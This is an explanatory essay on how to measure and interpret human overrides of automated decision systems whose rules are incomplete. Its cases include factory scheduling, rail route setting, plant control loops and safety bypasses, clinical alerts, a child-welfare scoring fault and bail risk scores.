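# Human override of automated decision systems with incomplete rules: measuring it and reading the trend

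## What an override is and why incomplete rules make it necessary

A human override occurs when a person rejects or changes an automated system's decision, or stops the system before it decides. Overrides happen wherever software assigns work or controls a process. For example, a planner may move a job that the scheduling program put on the wrong machine, or an engineer may refuse a command that an AI agent proposes. These systems follow rules that omit things that matter in some cases. Organisations therefore give people the authority to override them, and many count how often this happens.

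If the number of overrides falls every quarter, the system may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be making as many as before while the people who watch it catch fewer of them. A manager who has to report whether the system has become safer cannot tell which is happening from the number of overrides alone.

*Human Aspects of Scheduling* (Boasson, 2007), a thesis on how factory planners use scheduling software, cites research that put the average rate at which users override the software's recommendations at 30 to 40%. A senior analyst at one large company told Boasson it was about 10%. The owners of such software believed that overrides cost them money, since they regarded the computed schedule as optimal and any other as worse. On that view, a falling override rate is always good news. Boasson thought some overrides might be saving the companies from bigger losses, and wrote that the reasons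 for overrides were not well understood.

### System, operator, override and residual risk

An automated decision system is software that issues decisions or actions that a person may change, such as a schedule, a route, a control setting or an agent's command. The operator is the person who supervises the system and has the authority to change what it does. An override is any act by which the operator rejects, changes, pre-empts or suspends what the system decided or would have decided. For example, a hospital coordinator overrides scheduling software by moving a patient out of the theatre it chose, booking an awkward case by hand before it runs, or switching it off for an afternoon.

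The definition of an operator includes authority because a person who can only observe a system cannot avert a harm they see coming, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The same is true of someone who has only what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace routinely ignores. How much power an operator needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that rates university applicants it may be enough that the reader can disregard the rating and report the problem to the supplier. When an operator's stop button does not work, a lack of overrides is no evidence about the quality of the system.

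A decision is wrong when it differs from what the system should have done. Incomplete rules produce wrong decisions that still comply with every rule in the program. A missed error is a wrong decision that the operator lets stand. Residual risk is the expected harm from missed errors and harmful overrides after all safeguards have acted.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the last term differently, for the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate and that human oversight, which European law requires for high-risk AI, is meant to reduce. This is the risk before the operator acts. Safety depends on the risk that remains afterwards, which includes any damage the operator causes. The paper also addresses this damage. In the most demanding form of oversight it describes, people intervene on erroneous outputs and leave sound ones alone, so oversight also reduces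 the risks that intervention introduces.

### Four gaps in the rules

Factory scheduling has the longest record of people correcting software whose rules were incomplete. The textbook problem is to schedule a fixed set of jobs on a set of machines in the order that scores best on some measure, such as average lateness. In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988) used a field study to compare that problem with the work of real job shops, where orders take different routes through shared machines. They found that the theory did not represent this work and applied only where conditions were fundamentally static and behaved like the models.

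Their study was preliminary, but its finding was consistent with what the theory's own founders had conceded. Conway, Maxwell and Miller wrote in their 1967 textbook that results from the idealised model did not solve any real sequencing problem and had to be combined with judgement and other data. People who later built scheduling systems for industry ran into the same difficulty, and their cases show what the rules tend to lack.

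Sometimes a rule is sound but the fact it needs is missing or wrong. Scheduling programs commonly take the state of the factory from an order-management system. *Scheduling in the Real World* (van der Krogt, Little and Simonis, 2009) observed that human schedulers working from the same records notice incorrect or missing entries and use their own knowledge to make up for them. The program cannot do this, so unless someone has built a check on the input, it computes a schedule from records that do not match the factory.

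A constraint may also be missing altogether. Van der Krogt and colleagues worked on the manufacture of contact lenses, where one step makes the moulds and the next casts lenses in them. This is an ordinary job-shop problem except that a fresh mould has to stabilise before use and then degrades, so casting must fall within a certain window of time. Standard job-shop algorithms could not guarantee that window, so the team had to write a specialised algorithm. These engineers knew about the constraint, but engineers often do not, because the factory's staff forget to mention it and notice the omission only when a prototype produces a schedule that looks wrong to them. Fox, Allen and colleagues (1983), in *ISIS*, an early attempt at scheduling with artificial intelligence, had already identified the crux of job-shop scheduling as determining and satisfying a large number and variety of constraints.

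When goals conflict, a program needs a rule for how much of one to give up for another. A factory that made mobile network equipment was moving from a production line to separate teams, or cells, each making its own group of products. Van der Krogt and colleagues showed its managers several small schedules. One used three cells with a single product group each, which let every team concentrate but left some teams idle while others finished. Another got the same work done in the same time with only two cells, but both had to make a mixture of products. The managers wanted the three-cell pattern for the first few months, while the teams learned the new arrangement, and the two-cell pattern after that. A program with either preference fixed in its objective would have made the wrong trade-off for part of the year, even though every schedule it produced would have been feasible.

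The remaining gap appears when conditions change after someone has written the rules. *Aversion Dynamics* (McKay and Black, 2006) describes a scheduler, called Ralph, whose work a researcher followed for six months. In one example, a large order is due on the last day of the month for a part that the factory has not made for half a year, and processing takes two days. Conventional software would probably release the job two days before the deadline. Ralph would act sooner because many things might have changed since the last run. He would start early enough to replace spoiled material and begin again, or send a small batch through first to check for problems. About 10% of his daily decisions concerned future risks of this kind, and McKay and Black report that those decisions anchored the rest of his plan. A low rate of intervention therefore does not mean that the interventions are unimportant.

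Better engineering can close some of the four gaps. The lens factory got its time window, and a data check catches many false entries. But MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, Systems and Human Issues in Production Planning, Scheduling and Control*, doubted that engineers could ever close them all in a complex and changing plant, because they would have to predict future conditions and the availability of every resource in great detail at the moment the program draws up the schedule. He concluded that reliance on people need not indicate a poor system. His argument is weaker for stable settings. McKay and Black themselves count assembly lines and steel mills among the places where mathematical scheduling has worked well, and a high override rate would be harder to justify there.

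### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists know the same difficulty from contracts, which cannot specify an outcome for every state of the world. The parties make mistakes, leave out terms that nobody could enforce, and stop drafting when another clause would take more effort than it is worth. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 2018 that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete in this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the causes are fairly similar: designers err, some of what people value is hard to measure, and engineering is expensive.

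Contracts work in spite of their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. A seller whose contract has no clause on packaging must still pack the goods properly. Software lacks this support, so a program without a rule about shared equipment may book the same item twice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to work out how an AI system could reproduce the human ability to use law and culture to fill gaps in an agreement. Where a system lacks that ability, the operator has to supply the missing terms case by case.

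The comparison with contracts holds up to a point. People usually discover a gap in a contract because one side loses by it and complains. But a rule missing from a schedule may cause a delay or an injury without anyone making the connection, so filling the gap depends on the operator noticing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled the idea mathematically in 2020. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. Because resources are finite, beyond some point a gain in one attribute requires a loss in another. In their example, the designer of a content recommender cares about four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose also that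 no score can fall below zero. The best result is then 5 on each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two. Its own measure rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to about 14.1.

More generally, continued optimisation of the incomplete objective eventually drives the person's utility below any given level if any large enough change to the world ends in an impossible or undesirable state and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the model, the remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals.

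A program that chooses among a dozen operating theatres is nowhere near that limit, and the theorem does not estimate how often anyone should intervene. It is useful here for its remedy, which is to revise the objective. That changes later decisions as well, whereas an override corrects one decision and leaves in place the rule that produced it, so the error will recur unless somebody also fixes the rule.

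### Approving, stepping in and reviewing

People exercise control over a system at different moments, and an operator's silence means something different at each.

Under prior approval, no decision takes effect until the operator accepts it. *Sharing Intelligence*, by Geoffroy, Gohring and Britt, describes advisory systems of this type, in which the software does much of the reasoning and the user has the final authority to follow or reject its advice. A person therefore accepts or rejects every decision, but that judgment may be worth little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or despite evidence against it.

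Under supervision, the system acts unless the operator steps in. The operator gives no verdict on the decisions that go through, so an hour without overrides may mean that the operator agreed with every decision or wasn't watching.

Review happens after a decision is made. The reviewer may reverse a single decision, if it is still reversible, or look for patterns across many. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from "systemic oversight", in which, for example, a designer watches a model's performance drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it. Because reversing a decision is an override but retraining changes the system, a log that mixes the two will mislead its readers.

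One system can pass through several of these arrangements. Geoffroy and colleagues built MAESTRO, a program for scheduling activities on spacecraft, to run on its own, with the user doing little more than setting parameters such as the weights on its decision criteria. They later found that it "occasionally did stupid things" and that a little user intervention helped a lot. They rebuilt the interface so that a user could make some choices, leave others to the program and change the division during a session. A month of overrides from such a system is hard to interpret without knowing which choices the user and the program each controlled at the time.

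### A hospital scheduler in numbers

In an invented example, a hospital uses software that makes 10,000 assignments a quarter, each of which gives a surgical case a theatre and a time. Two of the theatres share one device, but nothing in the software reflects this, so it sometimes books both for cases that need the device at the same hour. If the software already has a constraint against double-booking equipment, it is missing only the fact that the device is shared. Otherwise, it is missing the constraint as well.

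For this and other reasons, 400 of the 10,000 assignments are wrong. The operators change 280 of them and miss the other 120. They also change 192 assignments that were correct.

| | Operator overrides | Operator lets stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment wrong | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Assignment correct | 192 | 9,408 | 9,600 |
| Total | 472 | 9,528 | 10,000 |

Three rates describe the table. The error rate, *p*, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong: 400 of 10,000, or 4%. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of wrong decisions that operators override: 280 of 400, or 70%. The needless-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct decisions that operators override: 192 of 9,600, or 2%. The override rate, taken here per assignment, is the sum of the useful and the needless part:

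override rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f* = 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0472, or 4.72%.

About 41% of all overrides fall on decisions that needed no change, because *f*, although small, applies to a very large number of correct assignments. Some of these overrides do little harm. A coordinator who swaps two equivalent theatres wastes a few minutes, but one who moves a patient away from the only suitable equipment may cause an injury. A catch doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since the operator may replace one wrong assignment with another. The table holds only counts, so it can't show the residual risk, which depends on how much harm the 120 missed errors and the damaging overrides caused.

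The hospital's log contains only the bottom row of the table, 472 assignments changed and 9,528 left alone. To fill in the rows above it, someone has to determine whether each assignment was wrong, including those that nobody changed. Very different tables fit the same log. If the software were wrong 8% of the time and the operators caught only 36% of its errors, with *f* still at 2%, the override rate would again be 4.72%, but the operators would miss 512 errors instead of 120.

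## Recording overrides and choosing what to divide by

The hospital's 472 overrides are all assignments that a coordinator changed after the software made them. Coordinators can also get a different result in other ways, some of which leave no changed assignment. Before anyone can calculate a rate, the log's designers have to decide which acts count as overrides and how to record each one.

### Acts that a log should tell apart

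When a coordinator rejects an assignment, the software or a colleague has to find another. A coordinator who edits an assignment keeps most of it and changes a detail, such as moving the start time from 9.00 to 9.30. If the log labels both as "changed", readers can't tell a half-hour adjustment from a refusal. In both cases the software's original decision exists, so anyone can compare it with what replaced it.

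Overrides are harder to record when the operator acts before the system does. British signallers work with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a program that sets each train's path according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. A signaller who expects ARS to make a poor choice can set the route first. But ARS does not show which route it is about to set (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018, *Understanding Is Key*), so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in. They may set the same route that ARS would have set a few seconds later. Nobody can separate these cases from real disagreements unless the program computes and stores the choice it would have made.

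Signallers can also disable ARS over one section of track or switch it off completely. Complete switch-offs are fairly rare and generally happen during extreme disruption, according to earlier research cited by Balfe and colleagues. A switch-off may produce a single line in a log, however many decisions it displaces. If the hospital turned its scheduler off for an afternoon and booked 40 cases by hand, the log could show one event, 40 displaced decisions or four hours. The log needs a start time, an end time and the decisions people made in between to provide all three figures.

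Some changes never appear in the log as overrides. A coordinator who wants a particular theatre can mark the others as closed and accept the only assignment the software can then make, which the log records as agreement. Operators of oil refineries and chemical plants have done something similar to model predictive control, software that uses a model of the plant to adjust many settings together and push production towards its most profitable point. The operators set the limits within which the software works. Around 2002, *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, by the Honeywell engineers Desborough and Miller, reported that as many as 30% of these controllers were inoperative. Operators had made a similar number ineffective by tightening the limits until the software could hardly move anything. Counting only the controllers that were switched off would have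 missed this second group.

Logging changes to inputs and limits alongside the system's decisions can expose some of these workarounds. For example, if a theatre closes just before the software runs and reopens just afterwards, it is worth asking why.

### The non-stopping setting at Witham

On 24 January 2013, a train travelling at almost 100 miles an hour struck and killed a cyclist on the Motts Lane level crossing near Witham, Essex. The warning light was red. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) looked into why people there often crossed against the light, and found that signallers had been using one of their settings for a purpose its designers had not intended.

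The rules for the crossing required at least 40 seconds' warning. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014) explains that trains calling at Witham station, 700 metres away, took longer to reach the crossing than trains that ran straight through, so signallers had two settings for trains coming from London. Under the "non-stopping" setting, the crossing lights turned red when the train was 1,917 metres away, about 42 seconds at full speed. Under the "stopping" setting, the signal at the end of the platform stayed red as the train drew in. The crossing lights turned red after 75 seconds, and the signal cleared ten seconds later. A train that left as soon as the signal cleared reached the crossing about 44 seconds after the lights had turned red.

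Some signallers used the non-stopping setting for every train from London, because drivers who were running late had asked for a clear run through the station and signallers did not want to send a train unnecessarily towards a red signal, which it might pass by mistake. Each time they used it for a train that stopped at Witham, the crossing stayed closed for at least three and a half minutes, and often for more than five. RAIB estimated that the crossing was closed for about 41% of the morning and evening peaks.

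The setting was a normal entry on the signaller's workstation, so a log of overrides would have shown nothing unusual. The people harmed were at a crossing that had no telephone, so they had never been able to ring the control centre to ask about the wait. RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained the signallers to use the stopping setting since 1996, or that staff from Network Rail, the railway's owner, had measured the actual warning times on their visits.

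RAIB considered it only possible that the cyclist ignored the light because he was used to long waits. The train that hit him did not stop at Witham, so the non-stopping setting was correct. The lights had been red for about 45 seconds when the train arrived.

After the accident, Network Rail told signallers to choose the right setting for each train. Closures for stopping trains became shorter but still lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 minutes. The remaining fault was in ARS, which set the route out of the station only after the train had reached the platform. This turned the crossing lights red at once and skipped the 75-second delay. The designer of ARS had apparently tried to prevent long closures without realising that the signalling system already had a delay for that purpose.

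A record of how long the lights stayed red would have exposed both the signallers' habit and this design fault, while even a perfect record of their settings would have exposed only the habit. RAIB recommended a search for other places where local practice might lengthen the wait. It later recorded that Network Rail had responded with a project to identify every automatic crossing that took too long, and why. Where operators can steer a system in ways that aren't logged as overrides, it is safer to measure the effect as well.

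### How signallers differ

The most detailed observations of ARS in use come from the study by Balfe and colleagues. A researcher sat with signallers at eight workstations in four control centres, three times at each, always from 4.30 to 6 p.m. The 24 observations covered 21 men, three of whom the researcher happened to observe twice. All had at least five years' experience with ARS. Every five seconds the researcher noted whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or having "quiet time", which meant anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper.

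The signallers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, ranging from 1% to 19%. This range overstates how much individuals differed, because the workstations controlled different stretches of railway and their averages ranged from 4% to 13%. Traffic was nearly identical only for observations at the same workstation, and even there people differed, with standard deviations of two to six percentage points. One signaller worked at the same workstation on two days when everything was reportedly running smoothly, yet the time he spent intervening differed greatly between them, and the researchers could not explain why.

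These percentages measure time at the controls rather than the number of overrides. The researcher coded an intervention whenever a signaller pressed the trackerball's button or used the automation system's keyboard, but signallers also used the keyboard to look up timetables. An average trackerball intervention lasted eight seconds, so 9% of 90 minutes is about 60 interventions, but the figure does not show how many of them changed what ARS would have done. One signaller chose not to use ARS at all, so the routes he set were ordinary manual work.

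At the end of one session, each signaller also rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. Balfe and colleagues sorted the signallers into low-, medium- and high-intervention groups by comparing each with the others at the same workstation. They excluded repeat observations and two sessions with significant disruption, which left only 19 people, with eight in the low group and five in the high group. The low group agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, that they could rely on it, and that they trusted it. The high group agreed more strongly that it was very unpredictable. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought ARS was, although laboratory studies had usually found competence and reliability to matter most.

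With so few people, the result is only suggestive. The researchers compared groups on 19 statements for each of three activities (monitoring, intervening and quiet time), making 57 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance, but nine did, so there is probably some real difference, though any one of them could be due to chance. It is also unclear what causes the difference. Signallers who understand ARS may see less need to step in, or those who seldom step in may have had fewer chances to discover that they misunderstood it. The researchers recorded how well signallers thought they understood ARS but did not test their understanding.

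The study also did not assess whether the interventions were right. Balfe and colleagues point out that some signallers may have stepped in early and prevented a problem, while others may have been more efficient. A signaller who intervened for 1% of the session could have been an excellent judge of ARS or could have been inattentive. Poor feedback makes it harder for signallers to judge the system, but Balfe (2010) found in an experiment for her doctoral thesis, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, that ARS still reduced their workload and improved performance.

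The differences between signallers are reason enough to log who was on duty and at which workstation. Without that record, a change in the override rate caused by a new roster could be mistaken for a change in the system or its traffic.

### Time in manual and bypassed safety functions

In a chemical plant, a controller may adjust a valve continuously to hold a temperature at its target. The sensor, controller and valve together form a control loop. An operator takes over by switching the controller to manual and setting the valve directly. Because there are no separate decisions to count, engineers usually measure how long the loop runs in manual.

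*Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* (Sullivan, 2020) describes one such measure, the service factor. An engineer scores each of the loop's recorded readings 1 if the controller was working normally and 0 if it was in manual or otherwise not in full control. The service factor is the average of these scores. A loop that spends 18 hours of a day under normal automatic control scores 0.75.

Counting switches to manual can give the opposite impression from measuring time in manual. Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* treats the number of mode changes and the percentage of time in the normal mode as separate measures. Suppose one loop is put in manual on Monday morning and left there all week, while another is switched to manual 20 times for a minute each. The second loop looks worse by count, but it spends 99.8% of the week in its normal mode, while the first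 spends no time in its normal mode after the switch.

Long periods in manual used to be common. Desborough and Miller classified 26,000 controllers from many process industries and put 36% in a category they called "open loop", meaning that for more than 30% of the data the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit. The 36% is not an override rate, because an output can reach its limit without anyone touching it. Open loop was also the normal state for some of these controllers, such as one used only during start-up. Many of those in manual were obsolete or had an operating problem that made automatic control impossible. The figures are more than 20 years old, but it is still difficult to tell a deliberate override from equipment that nobody has repaired.

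Desborough and Miller also describe how one change can lead to many others. An operator on the night shift adjusts a controller for maximum production. The day operator, who doesn't know this, is trying to save energy and gets repeated alarms from the controller. He switches it to manual and has to make further changes by hand for the rest of the shift. The event log would contain a long series of interventions with a single cause, and an engineer could find that cause only by reading the two shifts together.

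Plants keep stricter records when staff disable a safety function, which is a set of sensors, logic and valves that automatically brings the process to a safe state. For example, it may close the filling line when a petrol tank is nearly full. Staff bypass a safety function to test it, to start the plant, or to keep running while they replace a faulty instrument. The useful measure is how long the plant runs without the function. A rate per decision would mean little, because the function may go for years without having to act.

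IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, therefore treats a bypass as temporary and conditional. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky*, a paper from a company that sells bypass software, reproduces the relevant clauses. Operators must know the maximum time a function may stay in bypass. The plant may continue to run during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has determined that other measures provide adequate protection. A note to the standard suggests that plants also consider limiting how many bypasses are active at once.

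At TOTAL's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a safety bypass can last at most 60 hours unless a supervisor authorises an extension, according to Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*. When the extension runs out, the refinery must put an equivalent form of protection in place. The procedure forbids a bypass during any upset whose cause is unknown, so an operator who suspects a faulty level sensor must first confirm the fault from other signs, because the tank may really be overfilling.

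The safety function on Deshpande's tank is rated SIL 2, which means it should fail on fewer than one in 100 of the occasions when it is needed. Sixty hours is about 0.7% of a year, so a single bypass of that length would use up about two-thirds of the permitted failures if nothing replaced the function. This is why Kenexis, a consultancy, holds that the acceptable amount of bypassing depends on what the designers originally assumed.

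### Several rates from one quarter

The hospital's scheduler makes separate decisions, so its managers can choose among several denominators. Suppose the log also records that coordinators opened 4,000 of the 10,000 assignments, including all those they changed, and staffed the scheduling desk for 780 hours. Suppose also that 500 of the assignments were for high-risk operations and coordinators changed 60 of these.

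| Denominator | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| All assignments | 472 ÷ 10,000 | 4.72% |
| Assignments that a coordinator opened | 472 ÷ 4,000 | 11.8% |
| Hours at the desk | 472 ÷ 780 | 0.61 per hour |
| High-risk operations only | 60 ÷ 500 | 12% |

The rate over all assignments, including the 6,000 that nobody opened, measures how often the final schedule differed from the software's. The 11.8% rate measures how often coordinators changed an assignment after opening it. Opening an assignment is only weak evidence of attention, however. When Balfe and colleagues tested their method, they saw signallers lean back with their hands behind their heads and could not tell whether the signallers were focusing on the screens at all.

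The hourly rate, one override every 99 minutes, is useful for planning staff, but it would double if the hospital scheduled twice as many cases in the same desk hours and coordinators changed the same share of them. To assess safety, managers would do better to start with the high-risk operations, where a missed error could do the most harm. Coordinators changed 12% of these assignments, compared with 4.3% (412) of the other 9,500. The high-risk rate is less stable because the group is smaller. Ten more overrides would raise it by two percentage points, but would raise the overall rate by only a tenth of a point.

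A denominator can also change without anyone noticing. If the hospital gave the software 2,000 more routine bookings, and coordinators neither opened nor changed any of them, the overall rate would fall from 4.72% to 3.93%, while the rate among opened assignments would stay at 11.8%. Other fields divide by other units, such as miles for self-driving cars or approval prompts for AI agents, and these can shift in the same way.

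The count of overrides depends on similar choices. If coordinators had also switched the software off on ten afternoons and booked 400 cases by hand, those cases would be missing from both the 472 overrides and the 10,000 assignments. Adding them to both gives 872 out of 10,400, or 8.4%. The log can also overcount objections. A coordinator who moves one patient may have to move two others to make room, and the log will then show three overrides for one objection.

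### What each record should contain

The refinery's bypass form is a good starting point, because it makes staff write down what they would otherwise have to remember. It asks for the type of bypass, the reason, the equipment affected, who installed it and when, and which precautions apply while it lasts. Deshpande reports that the old paper forms existed in several copies, which could show different states of the same bypass, so the refinery moved to an electronic one. A scheduler's log needs similar fields, plus some that show what the software had decided. In the hospital, a record of one override might look like this:

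| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and software version | Case 2117, version 5.2 |
| Relevant inputs and recent changes to them | Device listed as free in both theatres; no recent changes |
| Original output | Theatre 4, Tuesday, 9.00 |
| Type of act | Edit, after the software issued the assignment |
| Final decision | Theatre 4, Tuesday, 11.30 |
| Person | Duty coordinator |
| Reason | Theatre 3 needs the shared device until 11.00 |
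| Time available | Issued Monday 15.00; opened 15.40; list final at 17.00 |
| Linked changes | Case 2140 moved to make room |
| Outcome | Both operations went ahead; device free at 11.05 |

The log has to save the original output before the coordinator's edit overwrites it. When a coordinator books a case before the software runs, there is no output to save, but the hospital can have the software compute an assignment and store it without acting on it. When the software is off for a period, the log also needs to record when that period started and ended and which theatres were affected.

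A short list of reason codes makes the reasons easy to count. It should leave room for a written explanation, because its designers will not have foreseen every gap in the rules. The refinery's form also has a field for the repair order number. A scheduler's log could likewise record the number of the request to correct the software, so that someone can check whether the missing fact about the shared device ever reached the people who maintain the software.

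In the example, the coordinator had 80 minutes between opening the assignment and the list becoming final. Another assignment might take effect two minutes after the software issues it, and a coordinator who lets that one stand may not have had time to read it. The hospital therefore also needs the times and original outputs for assignments that nobody changed, and whether anyone opened them. Without these records, it could not calculate most of the rates above.

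Someone has to add the outcome after the operation. It will show what followed from the coordinator's choice, but we usually have to infer what would have followed from the software's choice. Here the theatre's records help. They show that the device was in use until 11.05, so a case that needed it at 9.00 would have had to wait.

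## Judging whether an override was right

The theatre's records supported the coordinator's decision to move case 2117, but most overrides leave no such evidence. Sometimes no record can show what the other choice would have led to. If a judge detains a defendant whom a risk-scoring program recommended releasing, nobody will learn whether that person would have returned to court. The court does find out when a judge releases someone against the program's advice, so it can check only the lenient overrides against what happened next.

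A fair judgement of an override depends on what the operator could have known at the time, because even a visible outcome can mislead. Suppose an emergency needs a particular theatre on one afternoon in ten, and a coordinator keeps it free every afternoon by moving a routine case. On the other nine afternoons the move looks needless, but the policy is still right if delaying an emergency does more than ten times as much harm as moving a routine case. Ralph, the factory scheduler who started orders early in case material spoiled, would have looked wasteful whenever nothing spoiled. Bad outcomes can mislead too. A patient who develops an infection after a change of theatre might well have developed it anyway.

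### Expert review

The simplest way to judge an override is to ask people who know the work. Hospitals have done this with prescribing software, which warns doctors when a drug order seems to conflict with a patient's allergies, other drugs or kidney function. A doctor can override the warning and place the order. In published figures, doctors override from roughly half to nearly all of these warnings, which could mean that they ignore real dangers or that most of the warnings are irrelevant.

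Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, studied about 157,000 warnings. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged an average of 53% of the overrides appropriate (the matching figures are a coincidence). The override rate alone did not show which types of warning doctors were right to override. Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

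Experts can also judge whether the warnings were valid, regardless of how doctors responded to them. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built a program that flags a treatment decision when it is unusual for patients in a similar condition. They tested it on the records of heart surgery patients from 2002 to 2006 and asked 15 critical care specialists to assess 222 of its alerts. The share that the specialists considered valid ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual decisions. Even in that group, a doctor would have been right to dismiss about one alert in three.

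Reviewers can judge an override only from what is in the record. If a patient told the doctor that a supposed allergy was just an upset stomach, and the doctor didn't write this down, a sound override will look careless. Reviewers who know the outcome of a case may also find it hard to ignore. The hospital could reduce this second problem by giving two experienced schedulers the original inputs and both assignments, without revealing the outcome or which assignment came from the software. If the two disagree, the hospital should record that, since it shows how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

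### Field experiments

An experiment tests overrides by their results instead of by reviewers' opinions. If the overrides that take effect are randomly selected, the cases where they do should be similar on average to the cases where they don't, so a difference in results can be attributed to the overrides.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know why customers have started to buy it.

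If the retailer had looked only at the overall result, it might have stopped its merchants from overriding at all, which would have removed the good overrides along with the bad. Letting them override only on growing products would have kept most of the benefit at less cost.

Experiments like this suit retailers because profit is easy to measure and a mistake costs only money. A hospital can't ignore a random half of its coordinators' objections to see how many patients are harmed. It could run such a trial on swaps between equivalent operating theatres, where only a few minutes are at stake, but it would learn little about the overrides that matter most for safety.

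The length of the trial matters too. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let its local managers set prices. The managers did not start using this power until two months in, so a six-week trial would have produced nothing to evaluate.

### A scoring fault in Allegheny County

Occasionally a fault creates something close to an experiment that would be unethical to run. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a program to help its child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the program also flags the report, and call workers need a supervisor's approval to close it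 without an investigation.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the score workers saw with the one they should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice.

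Workers overrode a flag when they chose not to investigate the report. They did this for 34% of all flags and 43% of mistaken ones. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

The county's later decisions suggest that the workers were right. When workers investigated a report whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county went on to offer services to the family more than half the time. It did so for 15% of the other investigated reports in that range.

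The fault was not random, however, so the comparison is weaker than a true experiment. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the score only for families with a recorded history, and those families may have differed in ways that a worker could hear on the phone. The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), therefore reanalysed the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a regression that accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The results again indicated that workers had avoided being misled by low scores.

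The evidence on mistaken flags was less reassuring. In the new analysis, which had only 41 such cases, workers seemed more likely to investigate reports with a mistaken flag than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but together they are weak evidence of automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because workers may have resisted mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still have followed some of them.

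In both analyses, the "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from the right data, and it may be a poor guide to the danger a child is in. When workers closed a report without investigating, the researchers could not tell whether an investigation would have found anything.

### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

When many people handle similar cases, some will make the choice that others reject. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this fact to study bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city has given judges computed risk scores since the mid-2000s, and the study covers a version used from 2016 to early 2020.

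Bail judges there decide whether a defendant goes free before trial, and the law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. Researchers can therefore measure every decision against the same standard. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 18% of the program's recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

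Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the program had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Simply comparing misconduct rates among the defendants each judge released would be unfair, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct.

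That group includes some people whom the judge detained, so it is unknown how they would have behaved if released. The court's rota helps with this because, within a given shift, chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, and some release more of them than others.

In an invented example, some judges release 80% of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. Other judges release 90%, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives 18%, the estimated misconduct rate if the program released everyone below that score. A judge who releases the same share of all defendants as the program would, and sees a misconduct rate of 20%, has done two percentage points worse than the program.

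In the real data, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the program, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the 90% figure unchanged.

The researchers also calculated that, without the random assignment of cases, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the program. That range allows for every possibility from none of the detained defendants misbehaving if released to all of them doing so.

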